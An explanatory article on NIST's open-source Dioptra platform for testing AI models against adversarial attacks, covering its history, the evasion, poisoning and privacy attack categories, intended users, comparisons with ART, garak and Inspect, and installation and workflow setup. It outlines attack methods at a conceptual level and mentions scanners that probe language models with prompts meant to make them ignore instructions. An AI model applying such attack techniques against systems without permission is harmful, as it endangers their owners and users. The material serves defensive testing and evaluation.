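# Dioptra, NIST's open-source platform for testing AI models against attacks

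## What Dioptra is and where it came from

Dioptra is free, open-source software for testing artificial intelligence (AI) models and recording the tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes it, mainly to measure how much deliberate attacks degrade a model, such as how many more pictures an image classifier gets wrong after someone has tampered with them. *Workflow Architecture*, a page of NIST's documentation for the software, describes it as "primarily a platform for executing custom code" in an organised and reproducible way. It has no set questions or pass mark. The user supplies the test as Python functions (Dioptra runs no other language), and the platform queues the runs, checks that the functions fit together and stores the results.

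Suppose a tester wants to know how well a classifier performs on altered images. She writes one function to prepare the dataset, another to train the model, a third to generate the altered images and a fourth to score the model on them. Dioptra runs the four in order and saves the trained model and the images to disk. To repeat the test on a different dataset, she replaces only the first function.

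This is the main reason NIST gives for building the platform. The *Motivation* page of NIST's documentation describes a "combinatorial explosion" of attacks, defences, model architectures and datasets. Slides from a June 2026 webinar (NIST, 2026) show five model architectures, three datasets and four attacks as examples of what a user might plug in, which makes sixty tests. Running each test with one of two defensive steps that clean up the input, or with neither, brings the total to 180. Researchers have mostly evaluated defences within a much narrower range of conditions, so it often remains unclear whether a defence that stops one attack on one dataset will have any effect on another attack.

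NIST, the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce, writes guidance and develops test methods but does not regulate AI companies. Dioptra belongs to its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), where government and private companies work together on security problems. Much of the programming has come from the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government and has staff at the NCCoE. *Dioptra Test Platform*, NIST's official record of the software, lists fifteen authors, eleven from MITRE and four from NIST. Harold Booth, a computer scientist and one of the four NIST authors, is the project's contact.

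Dioptra comes from NIST's cybersecurity work. At a workshop in January 2026, NIST (2026) listed it among its cybersecurity projects on AI, separately from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the NIST body that arranges testing of commercial AI systems. This origin explains much about the software, including how its developers categorize what can go wrong with a model.

### Evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks

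Dioptra's developers were motivated by attacks on predictive AI models, which assign a label or a number to an input, whereas generative models produce text, images or actions. The developers sort attacks on predictive models into three broad categories.

An evasion attack leaves a trained model unchanged but alters its input so that the model gives a wrong output. For example, a shopper at a self-service till might put a printed sticker on a bag of cherries so that the camera system identifies them as onions. A person standing nearby would notice the sticker, but other evasion attacks add a faint pattern of noise to a digital image that people can hardly see. In the webinar slides, a classifier's top three guesses for an image containing a patch were toaster (30%), beagle (11%) and spatula (8%).

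A poisoning attack changes the training data so that the model learns something false or hidden. NIST's 2024 announcement of Dioptra, *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*, gives the example of a model that reads road signs. Someone adds misleading data to its training set, and the model then mistakes stop signs for speed limit signs. The fault is in the model before it is deployed, so the attacker does not need to alter any signs on the street.

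In a privacy attack, someone queries a model to learn about its training data or to copy its parameters, the numbers learned in training that determine its answers. For example, an insurer could submit a customer's medical details to a hospital's diagnostic model and infer from the confidence of its answer that the customer's record was in the training data. Successful evasion and poisoning attacks usually lower a model's accuracy, but a privacy attack does not, so testing for one requires a different measure.

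The grouping is older than the software. Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft numbered NIST IR 8269, after reviewing more than a dozen surveys of the field. They sorted attacks by whether they happen during training or during testing, which they defined as any use of the finished model. The training attacks were poisoning and "data access", in which the attacker gets hold of the training data. The testing attacks were evasion and three kinds of "oracle" attack: extraction, which copies the model; inversion, which reconstructs information about the training data; and membership inference, which is what the insurer was doing.

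Tabassi and colleagues named the possible consequences of attacks but deliberately did not quantify how likely or severe they would be, because they expected the risk to depend heavily on where an organisation deploys the model. Dioptra continues the work from there, and some of the same people contributed to both. Julian Sexton of MITRE co-wrote the draft and then worked on the software. Keith Manville, also of MITRE and now one of the software's lead presenters, was on the draft's technical review team.

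NIST withdrew the draft on 8 March 2023, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023) replaced it. The final version of that report has a separate chapter on predictive AI. The next edition, NIST AI 100-2 E2025 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), came out on 24 March 2025, and Dioptra's developers cite it for their three categories. A further draft, released in November 2026, concentrates on attacks on AI agents (NIST, 2026). The scheme changed little over these years. Dioptra's list omits data access, and oracle attacks have become privacy attacks, although the developers still write "Privacy or Oracle attacks".

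### What the attacker can see

How much harm an attack does depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the model. An attacker with white-box access sees the model's parameters, so she can calculate whether making each pixel of a picture slightly lighter or darker would push the model towards a mistake, then shift all the pixels in the harmful direction at once. If she has only black-box access, she sees just the model's outputs and has to keep altering the picture and checking the model's answer, perhaps thousands of times. Or she can train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge of its parameters, and hope that the picture that fools it also fools the original.

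Tabassi and colleagues put a "gray box" in between, for an attacker who knows some details, such as the architecture or the training data. They also split black-box access into two cases, one where the attacker has only some samples and one where the attacker can query the model. They called the second case "oracle" as well, so in older NIST texts the word means both a kind of attack and a level of access, which is a good reason to prefer the newer name for the attack. SC Media's *4 key takeaways from NIST's new guide on AI cyber threats*, a report on the 2023 edition, singled out black-box attacks because they require so little knowledge.

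A developer who tests its own model has the parameters and can run a white-box attack, which is usually the harder test, but a customer who reaches the model only over the internet cannot. Dioptra supports both kinds of test, since the level of access depends on the code and the model that the user brings. The results are not interchangeable, because a model that held up well against a black-box attack may still fail once its parameters leak or the developer publishes them.

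### From testbed to version 1.1.0

The first public record of Dioptra is *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, June 2021). It described a testbed for "security evaluations" of machine learning, with a modular design that let researchers swap datasets, models, attacks and defences. The developers have since reused that description almost word for word, but they replaced the evaluation of attacks and defences with the much broader evaluation of "the trustworthy characteristics of AI".

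Open-source development began in 2022 with an alpha, an early and incomplete version. In the file introducing the code, NIST said the alpha showed the project's direction but lacked the security features a large organisation would want before deploying it. That July, the NCCoE showed the testbed to the Information Security and Privacy Advisory Board, which advises NIST. According to Nextgov's *NIST promotes testbed to address threats targeting ML systems* (2022), Booth told the board that plenty of metrics already existed and that users should think hard about which ones they chose and how those related to the system they meant to deploy. NIST recommended that users of the tool write down their assumptions about threats and deployment, work out which attacks are relevant, build the experiments, and then pick the metrics that fit the most serious risks. It also asked them to consider whether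 the product needed machine learning at all.

By April 2023, the wider ambition for Dioptra was explicit. In the notice for a public talk in NIST's *NCCoE Learning Series*, the organisers wrote that the immediate focus had been on security and resilience but that users could "easily" add measurements of other characteristics. Adding them is easy in the sense that Dioptra will run whatever Python code it receives, but somebody still has to do the difficult work of writing the fairness or explainability test.

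NIST released version 1.0.0 of Dioptra on 26 July 2024. The release fulfilled a task in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required NIST to help with the testing of AI models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but NIST continued to develop the software.

A NIST spokesperson told SC Media, in *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*, that the main differences from the alpha were a web interface, user authentication, and provenance tracking, which records every element that went into an experiment. The web interface let people use the tool without working entirely in code, though the tests themselves remained code. Users could log in, but NIST's project description listed access controls, the rules about who may see or change what, as "coming soon", and still did so in version 1.1.0. An organisation that wants to keep one team's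 models away from another team should check the status of access controls before it puts both on one installation.

At that stage, Dioptra was still designed mainly to measure attacks on image classifiers. SC Media wrote that users could adapt it for other uses, such as speech recognition.

NIST was slow to put Dioptra on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public repository from which Python programmers usually install packages. Versions 1.0.0 and 1.0.1 were uploaded only on 17 January 2026, according to PyPI (2026). Version 1.1.0 followed on 19 February 2026 and was still the newest there in May. Dioptra runs as a group of containers, sealed packages that each hold a program together with everything it needs. According to the 1.0.0 edition of NIST's *Dioptra*, the project description on PyPI, the first step was to download the source code and build the containers. With version 1.1.0, users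 can download the containers ready-made.

NIST also changed the one-line summary at the top of that description. The 1.0.0 summary presented Dioptra as an environment in which "Machine Learning Security researchers" organise and run experiments. The 1.1.0 summary calls it a platform for assessing the trustworthy characteristics of AI and no longer mentions security researchers. The team's recent work partly fits this broader summary. At the June 2026 webinar, the presenters reported on two projects that don't require an attacker. They were using Dioptra to train and test Stratomod, a NIST model that classifies errors in the reading of genetic variants, and were preparing to demonstrate how Dioptra can track the provenance of a genomic analysis. The live demonstration at the same webinar, however, was of evasion attacks.

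### The Measure function

The phrase "trustworthy characteristics" comes from the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that NIST published in January 2023 for organisations that build or use AI. NIST defines a trustworthy AI system as one that does its job correctly and consistently, does not endanger people, withstands attacks and recovers from them, protects privacy and limits harmful bias. People must also be able to understand how it reaches its outputs, and someone must be open about the system and accountable for it. The framework divides AI risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, and applies to the other three. Map means identifying where an organisation will use a system and what could go wrong there. Measure means analysing, assessing and monitoring those risks, using numbers where possible. Manage means deciding what to do about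 them.

Dioptra supports the Measure function of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Suppose a company plans to put a sign-reading camera on a delivery robot. Under Map, its staff note that pranksters may put stickers on signs. Under Measure, they can use Dioptra to attack the camera's model with stickers of various sizes and count how many signs it misreads. Under Manage, they decide whether that count is tolerable and whether to retrain the model, add a second sensor or keep the robot off public roads. The staff also have to choose what to test during Map, since Dioptra will run the sticker attack and return a count even if the real danger is rain on the lens.

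NIST has changed how it describes Dioptra's support for the Measure function. In the project description for version 1.0.0, Dioptra provides tools to assess, analyse and track "identified AI risks". In the 1.1.0 edition, NIST's *Dioptra*, the tools instead track "identified AI potential benefits and negative consequences". The lists of use cases and key properties are identical in the two editions, so the new wording does not indicate a new kind of measurement. The documentation's home page, NIST's *Dioptra Overview*, keeps the older wording, "measure, analyze, and track AI risks".

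## Who Dioptra is for and when another tool fits better

NIST's list of intended users has grown. In 2022, according to Nextgov, the agency intended Dioptra for researchers, analysts and companies testing their own products, and thought consumers might one day use it to verify how a company had assessed a product. NIST's project description for version 1.1.0 lists six kinds of user. Three of them test models: the developer ("first party"), the customer or an evaluation lab ("second party") and the auditor ("third party"). The others are researchers, organisers of challenges, and red teams, which attack a system with its owner's permission. All six use the same software, but they differ greatly in how much of the model they can see, and that determines which attacks they can test.

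### What each user can test

A developer has the model's parameters, training data and training code, so it can test for evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. It is often the only party that can test for poisoning properly, because that requires adding bad data to the training set, retraining the model and comparing the two versions. Dioptra queues the training runs and stores each model with the settings that produced it, so a team can check whether adversarial stickers cause more errors in March's model than in January's. The developer supplies the model, the data and the attack code.

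A buyer usually gets much less access. If the vendor offers only an online service that takes a picture and returns a label, the only evasion attacks she can try are black-box ones. She can also guess which patients' records were in the training data, but she can't score her guesses unless the vendor reveals whether some of those records were used. She can't test for poisoning without the training data. But she does have data from the place where the model will be used, which the vendor often lacks. Once she has written code to send pictures to each vendor's model and convert the replies to a common format, she can use Dioptra to run the same test on all the models and keep the results together. She should check that the contract allows her to attack the product. An evaluation lab may be better off if the vendor agrees to hand over the model itself.

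The law or a contract determines what an auditor can access, which could be the whole model or a folder of reports. If the developer ran its tests in Dioptra, she can inspect snapshots of the code and workflows from the time of the tests. Otherwise, she has to rebuild the tests. She also has to supply the standard the model must meet, since Dioptra doesn't include one, and ideally some test images the developer has never seen.

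Dioptra suits researchers best. They mostly work with public datasets and models they trained themselves, so access is rarely a problem, and they are the most likely to need hundreds of combinations. A researcher with a new defence only has to add the function that implements it.

Organisers of a challenge could use Dioptra to test all the entrants' defences against the same secret images, but they would do better to collect the entries and run them on an installation that entrants can't log in to. If entrants uploaded their defences to the installation themselves, the images would be hard to keep secret because Dioptra doesn't yet have access controls. According to NIST's *Dioptra Components*, only a single "public" group of users exists so far.

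NIST suggests that a model's owner use Dioptra to expose the model to red teams "in a controlled environment". But as long as all users share one group, a red team meant to see only the model's answers may also be able to open the saved model. An owner who wants a strict black-box exercise should keep the model on a separate server and let the red team's code query it from Dioptra. Red teams have to supply their attacks as code, so Dioptra is an awkward choice for people who probe a chatbot by typing one prompt after another.

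### Could a small firm check a developer's claims?

When NIST released version 1.0.0, it said Dioptra could help government agencies and small to medium-sized businesses "assess AI developers' claims about their systems' performance" (quoted in ADMIN Magazine's *NIST Releases Open Source Tool for Assessing Risk of AI Models*). The software is free, so whether Dioptra suits such an organisation depends on whether it has the skills, code and hardware.

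Dioptra's users have to start programming almost at once, although SC Media wrote that the demos can help people with little programming experience get to know the platform. In the first tutorial, NIST's *Running Hello World*, the user writes a Python function, wraps it in a plugin (a collection of functions that Dioptra can run) and puts it into a workflow that prints a greeting. A real test needs several such functions. A plugin can import attacks from existing Python packages, but the tester has to understand them well enough to choose sensible settings. Someone also has to install and maintain the platform, which requires Docker (the software that runs its containers) and a Unix-like system, according to NIST's *Prepare Your Deployment*.

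The hardware Dioptra needs depends on the test. According to NIST's *Architecture Overview*, Dioptra runs on a laptop but with "strong computational constraints", and users can spread it over several machines so that the heavy calculations run on graphics processors (GPUs). For example, a white-box attack might adjust each picture in 40 small steps, running the model forwards and then backwards at each step to find which changes increase its error. Attacking 10,000 pictures would take 400,000 of these forward-and-backward passes, and the 180 tests in the webinar example would take 72 million if each needed as many. A laptop is enough for a few hundred small pictures, but a firm that wants to run all 180 tests will probably have to rent GPUs.

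NIST's claim is therefore true of a firm or agency that has at least one good Python programmer and a vendor willing to allow the tests. A town council with neither would learn more by paying an evaluation lab, or by asking the vendor for its test records and finding someone who can read them. Small buyers often most want to check a claim like "97% accurate". They don't need Dioptra for that, because a set of correctly labelled pictures and a short script are enough.

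### Attack libraries, benchmark harnesses and experiment trackers

On the front page of Dioptra's documentation, NIST refers readers to the *Motivation* page for a comparison with other tools, but that page doesn't mention any. A comparison would help, because tools with very similar descriptions do quite different jobs.

An attack library is a collection of functions that carry out attacks. The tester passes in a model and a picture, and gets back an altered picture that may fool the model. She has to choose the pictures, count the mistakes and save the results herself.

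A benchmark harness runs a model on a fixed set of test items and scores the answers by fixed rules, so that models can be compared on the same test. An experiment tracker stores the settings, scores and files from each run of a program. It works equally well for attacks and weather forecasts because it isn't designed for a particular kind of program.

Dioptra is closest to an experiment tracker, and one of its standard containers is a tracking server from MLflow, a widely used tracker. A tester can call an attack library from a Dioptra plugin and have the platform store the results, so choosing a tool often means deciding whether she needs the library, the platform or both.

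The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is an attack library that IBM started and gave to the Linux Foundation's AI and data branch in 2020. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, counted 74 attacks and 37 defences in it. ART is the better starting point for someone with one model, a few hundred pictures and a single question, who can get an answer from a short script without installing a platform. But six months later, they will have only the notes and files they saved.

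Two projects for the US military build on ART. DARPA, the military's research agency, paid for Armory as part of a programme on defending AI models against deception. The user picks a ready-made scenario, such as classifying images or recognising speech, and a configuration file sets the dataset, model, attack and defence. Armory is the closest of the tools here to Dioptra in purpose. It has much more ready to run, but gives users less freedom to rearrange the workflow. DARPA's programme ended in 2024, so anyone choosing Armory now should check that it works with current versions of PyTorch, the software most researchers use to build models.

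IBM developed HEART (Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)) for the defence department's Chief Digital and AI Office. It makes a selection of ART's attacks available through the interface that the department's testing tools share, so an evaluator can swap image classifiers and object detectors without rewriting the test. HEART is the better choice for a contractor who has to deliver results in that form. Most other people lose little by using ART directly.

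Many data teams already use MLflow to track their training. MLflow has no adversarial attacks, but such a team could add an ART script and have a good part of what Dioptra offers. The team would lack Dioptra's snapshots of plugins and workflows, its type checks and its web interface for assembling tests, but for two people working on one model, those may not be worth running another set of services.

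Garak and Inspect are better starting points for testing large language models. Nvidia's garak sends a model many prepared prompts meant to provoke failures, such as ignoring its instructions, and checks each reply automatically. According to AppSec Santa's *Garak vs Promptfoo*, it keeps a debug log, a record of every attempt and a separate list of those that exposed a weakness. This output suits security researchers who will process it with their own programs. AppSec Santa also warns that garak does not cover attacks on systems that look up documents, use tools or work in several steps, and that the rival scanner Promptfoo does.

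Inspect is a benchmark harness published by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Each Inspect test consists of a dataset of tasks, a procedure by which the model attempts them, and a scorer, and a growing companion library offers published tests. Inspect also requires programming skill; *inspect_ai*, an unsigned guide, rates the coding involved at four out of five. But a programmer can start from tests that other people have written, whereas in Dioptra she would have to write or import them.

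| Tool | Ready to run | Models it suits | What it records | Who maintains it | Release or upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dioptra | Tutorials and demos; the user supplies the tests | Any that Python code can reach; mostly image classifiers so far | Settings, scores, saved files, snapshots of code and workflows | NIST, with MITRE | 1.1.0, February 2026 |
| ART | 74 attacks, 37 defences | Predictive models for images, sound, video and tables | Nothing by itself | Linux Foundation project, started by IBM | 1.20 series in 2025 |
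| Armory | Whole scenarios with datasets, models and attacks | Predictive models for images, video and speech | Settings and scores of each run | Two Six Technologies built it for DARPA | Programme ended in 2024 |
| HEART | A selection of ART's attacks | Image classifiers and object detectors | Nothing by itself | IBM, for the US defence department | Depends on ART's upkeep |
| MLflow | Tracking server and web interface | Any | Settings, scores, saved files and models | Linux Foundation project, started by Databricks | Version 3, first released in June 2025 |
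| garak | A large stock of hostile prompts and automatic checks | Large language models | Every attempt, with a separate list of successes | Nvidia | 0.14.0 or later |
| Inspect | A library of published tests | Language models and agents | Each task, the model's answer and its score | UK AI Security Institute | Frequent small releases |

### Upkeep and adoption

Attack tools depend on other software that changes constantly, and a tool that nobody updates may stop working with new models. Owotogbe and colleagues studied how long developers maintain these tools. They started with 11 tools from an earlier review and drew 43 search terms from those tools' documentation and code. They used the terms to search GitHub, where most open-source developers publish their code, and kept up to ten results from each search. This produced 334 new candidates. They rejected 317, including tutorials, loose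 scripts and code that only reproduced a single paper, and added the remaining 17 to the original 11 for a sample of 28.

Owotogbe and colleagues called a tool active if its developers had made at least one commit (a recorded change) to the main version of its code in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Only five of the 28 tools were active: ART, SecML-Malware, SecML-Torch, ASTRA-RL and LLMart. Another 22 were inactive, and the owner of the remaining one had archived it, which makes the code read-only. Over two years, the median active project had 144 commits and seven contributors, while the median inactive project had no commits or contributors.

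Popularity was a poor guide to choosing a tool. CleverHans, one of the oldest attack libraries, had the most stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks), at 6,402, but its last commit was in 2023.

They also estimated how long projects last before becoming inactive, using the Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. The paper gives the median as 40.63 months in most places, but as 2.89 years, or about 34.7 months, in one. The two figures differ by almost exactly 180 days, probably because the lower one measures the time to a project's last commit and the higher one includes the 180 days without commits that defined a project as inactive. By either figure, half of these projects become inactive within three and a half years.

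An inactive tool may still work, since a small library that does one job may just be finished. Equally, correcting a spelling mistake is enough to count a project as "active". The sample also leans towards well-known projects, because the searches for whole projects kept only those with the most stars. The numbers still matter to a tester whose results have to stand for years. Owotogbe and colleagues advise recording the tool's exact version, its dependencies and whether anyone was maintaining it at the time. A tester who needs something other than evasion attacks also has fewer alternatives, since evasion made up 89.1% of the attack support they counted.

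The sample included ART but not Dioptra or any other tool in the table. Even if the search had found Dioptra, it would have failed an entry condition because its licence is not approved by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the usual definition of open source. NIST publishes Dioptra under CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence meant for texts and images. This makes no difference to someone who only wants to run the software, but a company that plans to build Dioptra into its own product should show the licence to its lawyers.

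Dioptra would have done well by the study's measure of activity. Version 1.1.0 came out a month after the cut-off date, so its developers were almost certainly changing the code during the 180 days before it. NIST's code repository held 1,019 commits by May 2026. But the work depends on two organisations and, ultimately, on one agency's budget, whereas 109 people have contributed to ART.

Signs of adoption are modest. Dioptra had 225 stars on NIST's GitHub page in November 2024, while ART had 5,784 in January 2026. Users can describe how they have applied a tool in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, but Dioptra's entry had no use cases in April 2026. This is weak evidence of low adoption, because contributing is voluntary and security teams seldom publish their tests. But the projects that Dioptra's developers presented at the June 2026 webinar were also their own,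 not outside users'. So a firm that wants to hear from an experienced outside user before committing to Dioptra may struggle to find one.

### Choosing a tool

Four questions settle most cases, in this order:

1. Does the model produce free text or take actions? If so, start with Inspect or garak. If it produces a label or a number, carry on.
2. Can the tester get at the parameters, or only the outputs? With outputs alone, she needs black-box attacks and should work out how many queries the vendor will allow.
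3. Will she run the test once, or many times with variations? For a single test, a script that calls ART is enough.
4. Will anyone else need to check or repeat the work? If so, or if there are many variations, she needs a tracker. MLflow will do if the team already has it and can keep its code in order, and otherwise Dioptra is a good choice.

A hospital might be choosing between three classifiers that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their output is a label, so the hospital moves past the first question. The vendors offer only online access, so the hospital can run only black-box attacks. If an attack needs 1,000 queries per X-ray and the hospital tests 500 X-rays, it will send each vendor 500,000 queries, which takes about 14 hours at ten a second. A vendor that charges per query may need to agree a price first. The hospital wants to repeat the test whenever a vendor updates its model,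 and its safety board will want to see the records. These needs favor Dioptra, with ART supplying the attacks, provided the hospital has a programmer to connect them. If it doesn't, it should hire an evaluation lab and ask for the complete records along with the score.

First, the hospital should measure how accurate each classifier is on unaltered X-rays from its own machines. This check takes an afternoon and rules out any model that does badly, however well it resists attack.

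Based on the first question, a team testing a customer-service chatbot built on a commercial language model would use garak and Inspect. The team could begin with a garak scan, which needs little preparation and looks for widely known weaknesses. Then it could write its own test in Inspect, perhaps 200 customer questions with agreed answers, including some in which the customer tries to access another person's order. If the chatbot looks up orders or issues refunds, the garak scan will miss much of the risk, and the team should have its Inspect test attempt those actions on a copy of the system with invented customers. The team could run the same prompts from Dioptra, but it would have to write the scoring and conversation handling that Inspect already has. That effort makes sense mainly for an organisation that tests its other models in Dioptra and wants all the records in one place.

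## Setting up Dioptra and building an experiment

Testers must make most of the important decisions before installing anything. According to Nextgov, NIST advised testers in 2022 to start with assumptions about the threat and the deployment, then pick the relevant attacks, build the experiments, synthesise the results and identify metrics for the highest-priority risks.

The company with the sign-reading delivery robot assumes that the robot will drive on pavements in one city, by day and at walking pace. It expects pranksters who can put a printed sticker on a sign but can't see the model's parameters or add pictures to its training data. It can therefore leave out faint digital noise, because a prankster can't edit the picture between the camera and the model. It can also leave out poisoning, provided it took its training pictures itself. The company builds experiments with stickers of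 several sizes in several positions, and works out which signs the model misreads at which sizes. It should write its assumptions down, because they can stop being true. For example, someone who buys a used robot might copy the model from it, and the company would then need a white-box test.

NIST lists metrics last, but it is safer to choose them before the first run, because a tester who has seen the results can pick whichever one makes her model look best. Overall accuracy would be a poor choice for the robot. If one sign in fifty is a stop sign, a model that misses every stop sign can still classify 98% of signs correctly. The company would do better to count the stickered stop signs that the model misses.

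NIST's question of whether the product needs machine learning also belongs here. If the city publishes a map of its signs, the robot may not have to read them.

### The size of the grid

Planning matters even more when the tester wants to compare many conditions. Suppose a researcher has 4 attacks, each at 5 strengths, and 4 defences, one of which is no defence at all, for comparison. She wants to try them on 3 models and 2 datasets, and to repeat everything with 3 seeds. (A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, so a new seed gives a slightly different model.) She needs

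4 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 1,440 runs.

If each run takes ten minutes, with the models already trained, a machine that does one run at a time will need ten days. A fifth attack would add 360 runs, or another two and a half days. She can cut the grid in several ways:

| Cut | Runs left | What she gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Drop two attacks that her threat assumptions rule out | 720 | Nothing, as long as the assumptions hold |
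| Use one dataset | 720 | Evidence that the result holds on other data |
| Use two strengths | 576 | The strength at which each model starts to fail |
| Use one seed | 480 | A way to tell a real difference between defences from luck |
| Start from one baseline and change one thing at a time | 42 | Every combination of two or more changes |

The last cut saves by far the most. The baseline and its 13 variations make 14 combinations, which she would run with three seeds each, for 42 runs in total. But she would try each defence against only one attack, so she shouldn't use these runs to recommend a defence.

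Working in two stages is usually a better compromise. She first runs every attack, defence and model at two strengths, on one dataset and with one seed, which takes 96 runs. Then she runs the most promising model with the two best defences, and with no defence, against every attack at every strength, on both datasets and with three seeds. That adds 360 runs, for a total of 456, less than a third of the full grid. She may drop a defence that would have done well on the second dataset. Luck will also have raised the first-stage scores of the model and defences she picks, so she should use new seeds in the second stage and report only those scores.

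### Installing the platform

Dioptra needs Docker, a Unix-like system and Python 3.11 or later. The user first downloads the containers. NIST's *Download the Container Images* lists three core containers, which hold a web server, the MLflow tracking server and Dioptra's REST API (a set of web addresses to which other programs send requests). The user also needs at least one worker, a container that runs jobs. In version 1.0.0, the core containers and the two standard workers took up just under 10 gigabytes, and the workers accounted for three-quarters of that. NIST signs the containers cryptographically and advises users to check the signatures and not to use any container that fails the check.

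Next, a small Python tool called cruft fills in a template with the user's settings, such as the server's address, the number of workers and the folder that holds her datasets. Every worker can then read that folder. She runs an initialisation script, then starts the platform with one more command. In the newest edition of NIST's installation guide, the template defaults to version 1.2.4 and the browser reaches Dioptra over an encrypted connection. Version 1.1.0 used an unencrypted one. With encryption, the user may have to import a certificate before her browser trusts the site.

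A user can control Dioptra through the web interface, a Python client or any other program that can send requests to the REST API. The web interface is the easiest place to build a first experiment, but it requires a separate form for each job. For a large grid, such as one with 1,440 jobs, a short loop with the Python client is more practical.

By default, the installation has two workers, one with PyTorch and one with TensorFlow, another package for building neural networks. Both run on the computer's ordinary processor (CPU). NIST's *Queues and Workers* also describes a GPU version of each. All four include the attack library ART, so a tester can use its attacks without installing anything else. If her code needs other packages, she has to build a custom worker.

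Each worker runs one job at a time. She can add CPU workers to run more jobs at once, but they share the same processor and memory, so adding more soon stops helping. Each GPU worker needs its own GPU. SC Media wrote in 2024 that the official tests of Dioptra's architecture used an NVIDIA DGX server with four GPUs. Such a machine could run four jobs at once and finish the 1,440 ten-minute runs in two and a half days. The default CPU workers are enough for the tutorials and for small models with small images.

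### Who can see and change what

Users log in with a password, the only method that NIST's *Users and Groups* lists. According to NIST's *Groups*, everyone has full permissions on the single public group. NIST has defined separate rights to read, change and share a group's contents, but it leaves the creation of new groups to a future release. NIST's project description for version 1.1.0 promotes the use of Dioptra in a "multi-tenant environment", but all tenants currently share the same group and its contents.

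This is riskier than in a program that only stores documents. A plugin is ordinary Python code, so anyone with an account can write one, run it on a worker and read the datasets folder. A colleague can also change someone else's attack function between two runs, by accident or on purpose.

In its *Deployment Template Reference* for version 1.1.0, NIST warns that Dioptra lacks a "comprehensive access control system" and recommends that the server accept connections only from the machine it runs on. People elsewhere can then connect through SSH, an encrypted remote login, which lets the administrator decide who gets in. The encrypted web connection in the newer version protects passwords on their way to the server but doesn't protect one user's files from other users. Two teams that must not see each other's models need separate installations, preferably on different machines.

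### From a Python function to a finished job

NIST's second Dioptra tutorial, *Adding Inputs and Outputs*, has one function, which draws random numbers from a bell curve and reports their average. It involves no AI model, but an attack function goes through the same steps to become a job.

The user pastes the function into a file in a plugin and puts the line `@pyplugs.register` above it, which makes the function a task that a workflow can call. The file also contains a small function that calculates square roots. It doesn't have this line, so a workflow can't call it, but the task can.

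Dioptra also needs a description of the task's inputs and outputs. It can infer most of this from type hints, the annotations in Python code that give each value's type. The tutorial's task takes a seed, a mean, a variance and a sample size, and returns a NumPy array, Python's usual format for a block of numbers. Dioptra has no built-in type for NumPy arrays, so the user has to register one. In the tutorial, the user names it `NumpyArray`, but Dioptra derives the name `np_ndarray` from the code and reports a missing type. The user fixes this by selecting `NumpyArray` from the list.

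She then builds an entrypoint, a reusable workflow, and decides which inputs to fix and which to leave open for each job. In the tutorial, she fixes the seed at 0 and both the mean and the variance at 10, and makes the sample size a parameter with a default of 100. She also attaches a queue, where jobs wait until a worker takes them. The queue must have the same name as the worker, such as `tensorflow-cpu`, or the worker won't find the jobs.

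The entrypoint contains the task graph, in a plain text format called YAML that uses indentation to show what belongs to what. For the delivery robot, one step of the graph might look like this:

```yaml
stickered_signs:
  add_sticker:
    images: $test_signs
    size: $sticker_size
```

The first line names the step, the second gives the task to run, and the other two supply the task's inputs. A dollar sign marks a reference to a parameter or to the output of another step. A later step can use the altered pictures by referring to `$stickered_signs`.

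Finally, the user creates an experiment, which is a container for entrypoints and their jobs, and starts a job in it. In the tutorial, she runs two jobs, changing the sample size on a form without editing the code. With a sample size of 100, the average is 10.2565, 2.56% away from the true mean of 10. With 10,000, it is 10.0200, 0.20% away. The robot's testers could change the size of the sticker from job to job in the same way.

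### Why the order of the lines doesn't matter

The example in NIST's *Task Graph* is closer to a real test. It has five steps, which train a model, make it more resistant to attack and score it. They run in a different order from the one in the file:

| Place in file | Step | What it does | What must finish first | Place in run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `rng` | Sets the random seed to 1234 | Nothing | 1 |
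| 2 | `trained_model` | Trains a model | `rng` | 2 |
| 3 | `predictions` | Runs the defended model on test data | `rng`, `defended_model` | 4 |
| 4 | `defended_model` | Trains the model further, on attacked data | `rng`, `trained_model` | 3 |
| 5 | `metrics` | Scores the predictions | `predictions` | 5 |

Dioptra treats each reference to another step's output as a dependency and starts a step only when everything it depends on has finished, so steps don't have to run in the order they're listed. The `predictions` step comes third in the file but runs after the fourth, because one of its inputs is `$defended_model`, the fourth step's output. This works as long as the references don't form a circle, since two steps that each needed the other's output could never start.

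The `rng` step sets the seed, but it has no output that another step could refer to, so Dioptra can't infer that it has to run first. Whoever writes the graph has to add `dependencies: [rng]` to the three steps that need it. Without those lines, Dioptra could set the seed after training. The job would finish without an error, and the tester might notice the problem only when a second run gave a different score.

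NIST uses the graph to explain the syntax, and a real test would need more steps. The graph scores only the defended model on a single test set, which can't show whether the defence helped. The tester needs at least four scores, for the model with and without the defence, on both ordinary and attacked pictures. She can get the other three without writing new code, by adding three steps that call the same prediction task with different inputs and scoring each result.

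### Saving models and scores

Steps in a task graph pass their results to each other in memory. To keep a result after the job ends, the user adds a second, shorter graph that lists what to save and how. Each saved item is called an artifact. An artifact task handles the saving and loading. According to NIST's *Plugins*, it has one function that writes the object to disk and another that reads it back. A later job can take the artifact as an input.

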